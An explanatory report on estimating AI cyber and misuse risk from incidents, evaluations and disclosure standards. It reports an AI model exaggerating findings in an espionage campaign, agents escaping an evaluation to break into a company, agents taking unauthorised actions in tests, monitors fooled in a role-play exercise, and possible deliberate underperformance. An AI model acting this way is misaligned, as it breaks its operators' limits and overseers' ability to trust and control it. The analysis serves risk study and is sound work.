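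Anthropic estimates that the AI model carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as using stolen passwords to move further into a network. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

A single confirmed success sets a lower bound on capability. In this case, a well-resourced group with the model and its own scaffold could break into real organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies. Successful runs on the undefended network of The Last Ones could not establish that, however many there were. But the lower bound applies to the attackers and the model together, so it does not show that a novice could have run the campaign or that the model could have run it alone.

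The report constrains the success rate much less. If "a handful" meant four of exactly 30 targets, the observed rate would be 13%, with an exact 95% interval of 4% to 31%. Even that interval assumes that the targets were a random sample and that Anthropic knew about every success. But the attackers chose the targets, and they may have tried some many times.

The agent intrusions of 2026 raised the lower bound in a different way. OpenAI's models escaped a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI agents could break into a real company's systems without a human attacker choosing the target. The incident did not show how often other agents would succeed, or whether they would succeed against better defences.

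Incidents inside evaluations have an advantage over misuse reports because the evaluator can count the attempts. In the AI Security Institute's tests with open internet access, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 attempts, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% if the attempts were independent. This rate measures how often agents exceeded their limits in that challenge, not how many attacks would succeed.

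Misuse reports published after deployment reveal abilities that many tests leave out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified it until it was no longer detected. In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These cases would disprove any evaluation that had concluded the same models could not help with such operations.

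### Estimating the number of events

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many successful attacks of a certain kind happen each year. Before seeing any incident reports, the analyst expects 10 and represents the uncertainty with a gamma distribution of shape 1. This distribution excludes negative values and is broad, with a central 95% range of 0.25 to 37 attacks a year.

If the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a constant average rate, and each event has the same chance of detection, the updated estimate is:

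*posterior mean = (1 + events detected) ÷ (1/10 + share detected × years observed)*

Suppose investigators detect two events in one year. If they detect half of all events, the original estimate halves to 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 a year. If they detect only one in twenty, it doubles to 3 ÷ 0.15, or 20 a year.

| Share of events detected | Estimate after no detections | Estimate after 2 detections | 95% interval after 2 detections |
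|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 1.7 a year | 5 a year | 1 to 12 |
| One in twenty | 6.7 a year | 20 a year | 4 to 48 |

The table also shows that an absence of reports is only weak evidence that events are rare when detection is poor. A year with no detected events lowers the estimate from 10 to 1.7 if investigators detect half of all events, but only to 6.7 if they detect one in twenty.

An analyst who doesn't know the detection rate learns even less. Suppose the analyst initially considers the two rates equally likely. Two detections are somewhat more probable if the rate is one in two, so the probability of that rate rises from 50% to 61%. The overall estimate is then 0.61 × 5 + 0.39 × 20, or about 11 events a year, close to the original 10.

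More years of data do not solve this problem. If investigators continue to detect two events a year for ten years, the estimates become 4.1 and 35. Each estimate is more precise given its assumed detection rate, but the two are further apart than before. Better information about the detection rate would help more than a longer record would if the rate remained unknown.

One way to estimate that rate is to compare two independent lists of incidents. If an AI developer identifies 20 campaigns, security companies identify 15, and five appear on both lists, the developer has found a third of the companies' cases. If it finds the same share of all campaigns, the total is about 60. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

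The lists are unlikely to be independent. Anthropic shares information about attackers with authorities and industry partners, which increases the overlap between the lists and makes the estimated total too low. If sharing raised the overlap in the example from five to ten, the estimate would fall from 60 to 30. An evaluator should therefore record who discovered each case first and exclude cases that one organisation found through the other's information.

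### Detection bias and missing attempts

A change in detection can also look like a change in the attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

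A fairly modest bias in detection could explain the whole rise. The odds that an account in the data was medium risk or higher increased about 2.5-fold. If Anthropic became about 2.5 times better at finding these accounts relative to low-risk ones, the rise would have occurred even with no change among attackers. Guru and colleagues also saw more use of AI for tasks inside compromised networks, which is some evidence of a real change, but better detection could have affected those figures too.

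The choice of accounts adds another bias. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts whose techniques they had enough information to classify. Anthropic probably has more information on serious cases because it investigates them more closely. Its 2026 misuse report likewise presents the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. Averages from either source would be poor estimates of ordinary misuse.

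The data still help with some inputs to a risk model. They show that people used hundreds of accounts on one company's models for malicious cyber activity in a year, although one person may hold several accounts. They also show where attackers seek help, with about 69% of the accounts using AI to develop tools such as malware and 6.5% using it to move between systems inside a network. SaferAI's risk models use the same catalogue of attack techniques as these data, so their builders could check whether experts have assumed much AI help at steps where few attackers ask for it. But low use at a step might mean that the model is unhelpful there, that attackers do not need it, or that its safeguards block the requests.

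Safeguards make a lack of incidents particularly hard to interpret. In the period covered by its 2026 report, Anthropic found one case of misuse involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, in which someone tried to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. All the other cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It is more likely that stronger safeguards or restricted access prevented misuse of Anthropic's most capable models than that those models are the least useful to criminals. However, the counts would look the same if attackers had avoided detection.

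Biological misuse is even harder to assess from incidents. An Associated Press story published by WDBO reports that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and strengthened the relevant safeguards in its latest models. A blocked attempt is evidence that someone sought help, but not that they would have succeeded with it.

An absence of incidents is better evidence when there were many opportunities for them and investigators would probably have noticed any. METR relied partly on such "noteworthy absences of evidence" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents working inside four developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR knew of no agent that, outside artificial scenarios, had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

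Monitoring at the companies had caught many other kinds of harmful behaviour, so the absence of incidents is some evidence that the risk is lower. But METR found that the quality of the monitors varied. One of its researchers, playing the role of an AI model inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled them with modest effort. The researcher would have been much easier to catch if the monitors had also seen his or her notes and brainstorming, as they can with an AI model that reasons in text. The absence of incidents therefore lowers the risk estimate more when monitors can read a larger share of an agent's reasoning.

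### Which estimates can narrow before release

Incident data about a new model come too late to inform the decision to release it. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign while it was under way and published its findings two months later. Before release, the evaluator has only data on incidents involving earlier models, the new model's test results, and observations from any controlled use on real work.

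Evaluators can use these data to narrow their estimate of the score a new model should achieve under familiar test conditions. Evidence from earlier models can also rule out low estimates of capability. If an older model helped attackers break into government systems, evaluators can reasonably assume that a more capable successor could do the same, given the same scaffold and no stronger safeguards. Comparisons with real work can reduce uncertainty about how test scores relate to practical performance, as long as the work resembles the attack being assessed.

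Analysts can also use past incidents to correct a risk model's forecasts. If the model predicted 10 successful attacks a year with an earlier AI system, but incident data and a reliable detection rate suggest there were 5, the analyst has reason to halve the starting forecast for the next system. This correction becomes unreliable if attackers have learned better methods, the developer has changed the safeguards, or the new system makes a different kind of attack possible.

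Observational data cannot put an upper limit on what the new model could do with a method nobody has tried. They also cannot establish an attacker's chance of success if failed attempts go uncounted, or the uplift from AI if there is no credible estimate of what the same attacker would achieve unaided. They provide very little information about the rate of a catastrophe that has not yet happened, because even a long record without one is consistent with a small but unacceptable annual probability.

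## Where to spend further effort, what margin to keep and what to report

An evaluator with time and money left before a release can write more tasks, try more scaffolds, work harder on elicitation or collect better inputs. The best choice depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which results would change the next step. It also suggests starting with quick tests to see whether anything is worth investigating in more depth.

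### The value of another measurement

Suppose a developer wants costly safeguards on any model that can complete half of the hacking tasks that take skilled people 8 hours. The evaluator's best estimate of the new model's time horizon, after allowing for some improvement in elicitation, is 6 hours. Errors in a horizon are multiplicative, so the evaluator measures them in doublings. The standard deviation is one doubling, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the true horizon is between 3 and 12 hours. Of the variance of 1, 0.25 comes from the limited number of tasks, 0.15 from having tried only two scaffolds, 0.40 from elicitation and 0.20 from the human reference times.

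If the errors are normally distributed on this scale, there is a 34% chance that the model is above the threshold. A false alarm, where the developer adds safeguards to a model below the threshold, costs $10 million in delay and lost use. A miss, where it leaves them off a model above the threshold, costs $40 million in expected harm. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice when:

*probability of being above the threshold > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)*

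The right-hand side is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. The developer should therefore add safeguards, even though the best estimate is below the threshold. Adding them has an expected cost of $6.6 million, compared with $13.6 million for leaving them off.

A perfect measurement would be worth $6.6 million, because it would remove all risk of error. A real measurement is worth less. It saves money only if its result brings the probability below 20%, so that the developer can drop the safeguards, and dropping them will sometimes be a mistake. The table gives each measurement's average saving over all its possible results, before subtracting the cost of the measurement.

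| Next measurement | Cost | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 66% | 0% | $0 |
| Twice as many tasks | $400,000 | 54% | 2.2% | $340,000 |
| Six scaffolds instead of two | $100,000 | 57% | 1.8% | $220,000 |
| Elicitation by an independent team | $300,000 | 40% | 3.5% | $1,250,000 |
| Four times as many human timings | $150,000 | 51% | 2.6% | $470,000 |

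The costs are invented, and the elicitation row assumes that an independent team would cut the elicitation variance from 0.40 to 0.10. On these figures, each dollar spent saves about $4.20 for elicitation, $3.10 for human timings and $2.20 for scaffolds, while new tasks save less than they cost. Human timings would rank first by reduction in the total chance of a wrong decision, at 8.3 percentage points per $100,000 against 7.6 for elicitation, but that ranking treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm.

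An evaluator with real data can estimate the variances for tasks and scaffolds from reliability projections, and the variance for human times from repeated timings. The variance for elicitation is mostly a judgement about methods nobody has tried. Elicitation is therefore the row in the table with the weakest evidence, although it is also the most valuable, and an evaluator should check whether it would still come first with half the assumed benefit.

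More measurement can also be nearly worthless. If a miss cost $990 million, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability exceeded 1%. Even the independent elicitation team's results would lower it below 1% only about one time in 400, so the expected saving would be less than $30,000. The developer would do better to spend the $300,000 on the safeguards.

### How much margin to keep

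The 20% cutoff amounts to a safety margin. With an uncertainty of one doubling, a model estimated at 4.5 hours has a 20% probability of being above 8 hours, so the developer should add safeguards once the estimate reaches 4.5 hours. The independent elicitation work would reduce the uncertainty, and safeguards could then wait until the estimate reaches 4.9 hours.

Many evaluators would instead calculate an upper bound and check that it is below the threshold. A one-sided 95% bound would require an estimate below 2.6 hours. This is equivalent to treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, since 1 ÷ (1 + 19) is 5%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is stricter and implies a ratio of 39. A developer that picks a confidence level out of habit has chosen one of these ratios without discussing it. The same applies to the upper bounds that evaluators calculate when a model never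 succeeds.

An early-warning threshold also allows for the time until the next test. With the AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer that tests every three months could find its next model 1.6 times as capable. Since it needs safeguards at 4.5 hours, it should start preparing them when the estimate reaches about 2.9 hours.

A model can also become more capable after release, as users find better scaffolds or spend more on each attempt. The margin has to last only until the next test if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but for downloadable weights it has to cover every method users might discover later.

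Margins based on past errors can be much too small to cover a change in conditions. The AI Security Institute estimated a sevenfold increase in horizon from a larger token budget, which is more than four times the standard deviation for elicitation in the example. When evaluators know of a change this large, they should test under the new conditions, because no reasonable margin would cover it.

### How test difficulty and delay bias the estimate

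An estimate can also fall behind an AI system's true capabilities because nobody has built hard enough tests. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) analyses this with a simple mathematical model. The model places danger on a single scale and orders tests by the level of danger each can detect. The estimate is the highest level at which a test has detected a capability. In the model, tests above the system's true level never detect a capability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

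Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, which is the rate at which tests detect a capability that the system has. If sensitivity is constant, then:

*chance of detecting nothing above a given level = exp(−sensitivity × distance from that level to the true level)*

In Bova and colleagues' illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the danger threshold is at 5. They compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive, and their results imply sensitivities of about 2 and 0.5. On average, the estimate soon settles below the true level by 1 ÷ sensitivity, which is half a unit for the strong tests and two units for the weak ones. They call this bias positive, but by their formula it is negative, so the tests understate the danger.

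They then suppose that evaluators have few tests for levels above 6, where sensitivity falls to 0.1. By the time a system reaches level 10, the chance that the weaker tests have missed the crossing at 5 is:

*exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = 41%*

With weak tests at every level, it would have been 8%. The strong tests below level 6 still detect the crossing 91% of the time, but they help little in tracking progress after it. As the true level rises from 6 to 10, the average estimate rises only from 5.5 to 6.4, so progress would seem to have almost stopped.

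Putting all the effort into the hardest tests causes the opposite problem. If sensitivity is 0.1 up to level 6 and 2 above it, the average estimate is only about 1 when the system reaches the threshold at 5. The hardest tests eventually detect the crossing, but the developer gets almost no warning. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current estimate and harder ones.

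They measure delay in units of AI progress. With constant sensitivity, the average delay in detecting the crossing is 0.5 units for the strong tests and about 1.5 for the weak ones, not counting crossings that the tests never detect. If AI systems took six months to advance one unit, the delays would be three months and about nine months.

All these numbers are illustrative, and some of the assumptions are generous. The formula treats tests at different levels as separate chances of detection. A miss is more likely than the formula gives if one poor scaffold undermines every test or if a system deliberately underperforms. The model also assumes there are no false positives, though broken tasks and lenient graders can produce them. Detection doesn't guarantee a response either. Bova and colleagues warn that staff facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then write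 new tests to justify the dismissal.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

OpenAI has sometimes tightened its safeguards before it knew that a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model it had launched at that level in that field. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On September 1, after further tests, it designated the model Critical.

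The main argument for acting early is that safeguards take time to build and the harm from a missed capability may be irreversible. Astra probably already had much of its ability in August, so waiting for the designation would have left a very capable model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. In the earlier example, too, adding safeguards was the better choice even though they would be unnecessary two times in three.

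Precaution also has drawbacks. Pausing work delays research, and limiting a model's cyber functions keeps them from defenders who want to find flaws in their own systems. A competitor that takes fewer precautions may gain customers. Putting a model in the higher category as a precaution can also weaken the developer's incentive to measure, because better tests of the same threshold can then only show that the precautions were unnecessary.

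"Cannot rule out" is also too vague to show whether a precaution is proportionate, because a developer could use the phrase for a 2% probability or a 40% one. Publishing even a rough probability would let outsiders judge whether the response fits the likely harm. It would also help build a record of how often precautionary warnings turn out to be right, which a single warning confirmed by further tests cannot show.

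### What reporting standards require

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts and limited the checklist to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, though they think it would be easy to extend. It assesses how well a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

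In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its own guidance, *Best Practice*, for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. A companion piece by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, covers disclosure for evaluations of all kinds.

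| | McCaslin and colleagues | The Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Uncertainty measures and number of runs | Standard errors or intervals, repeated trials, power analysis where possible | Confidence intervals in almost all evaluations |
| Design | Elicitation methods and results under other test conditions | A record of the settings tried and discarded | Settings, and reasons for the choice of method |
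| Interpretation | Results that would rule a capability in or out, falsification conditions, notable disagreements | Out of scope | Limits on how far the results generalise |
| Records | An example question and answer | Full logs, software version and all settings, for the evaluator to keep | As much as is safe for each audience |

The three agree most closely about sampling error. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. It adds that a second model scoring 87 might be no better, because the intervals overlap. That is good advice for a reader who has only the two scores, but a paired comparison of the models' answers to the same questions could still reveal a real difference.

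The Network also recommends tuning prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the items and reporting results only on the rest. This prevents evaluators from tailoring a scaffold to the items they report on, but it makes the results of a small suite less precise. In the earlier example of 40 tasks with one attempt each, reporting on only 12 would raise the standard error from about 7 percentage points to 13. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items in the tuning set usually matters more. The guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, such as simulated network attacks, although the Network considers many of the same practices relevant to them.

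None of the three requires evaluators to report an overall error that combines sampling, design and inputs, or the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. An evaluator could report a narrow interval from a single scaffold and still meet most of their requirements. The STREAM checklist comes closest to preventing this, because it calls for results under other conditions and for the findings that would overturn the conclusion.

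Researchers are also trying to find out which practices experts agree on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices, and its authors were already using the review in a Delphi study of possible consensus standards. They caution that the review may favour highly cited work and relied on subjective judgement, although two people took part in each step.

### Whether outsiders can check an estimate

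Published reports have often fallen short of these standards. McCaslin and colleagues found that reports frequently omit basic details of their methods, and that some developers alter a published benchmark without clearly explaining the changes. For example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its o3 model. The change probably improved the test, but the scores were no longer comparable with published ones, so readers needed to know exactly what had changed. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most evaluation reports leave out important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

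Without results for each task, a reader often cannot even calculate the sampling error. For a score of 30% on 40 tasks with five attempts each, the margin of error could be between about 6 and 14 percentage points, depending on how much success rates vary between tasks.

Attempt-level data also let readers redo the analysis when they disagree with a decision. They could count cheating as success or exclude it, drop the public tasks, or fit another curve. Outside analysts could reanalyse METR's time horizons because they had the task results. Reporting the configuration matters just as much, because without it readers cannot explain gaps like the one between Anthropic's and METR's RE-Bench scores for the same model.

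Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers will usually have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. She writes about the risk of losing control of AI, but the argument applies equally to estimates of misuse. She adds that published evidence helps outsiders tell competent evaluators from lenient ones and lets competing developers learn from each other, since social and legal obstacles make private sharing hard. She concedes that METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack fell short of this standard because it described the methods but did not include the prompts or code.

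Some secrecy is justified, because transcripts of a successful attack could help criminals and publishing tasks risks contamination. ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the model's developer. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show sensitive details to an independent body and publish a statement from it.

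But most statistical checks don't need the dangerous material. A developer could publish a table with one row for each attempt, giving an anonymous label for the task and its source, the time a human needs for the task and how the evaluator obtained that figure, the scaffold, the token limit, the tokens used and the outcome. The table could also mark refusals, suspected cheating and runs that a monitor stopped. For 40 tasks with five attempts each, it would have 200 rows. Readers could then recalculate the intervals, group related tasks, compare any scaffolds tested and plot the score against the token budget. Someone with access to the transcripts would still need to check for broken tasks, undetected cheating and poor elicitation.
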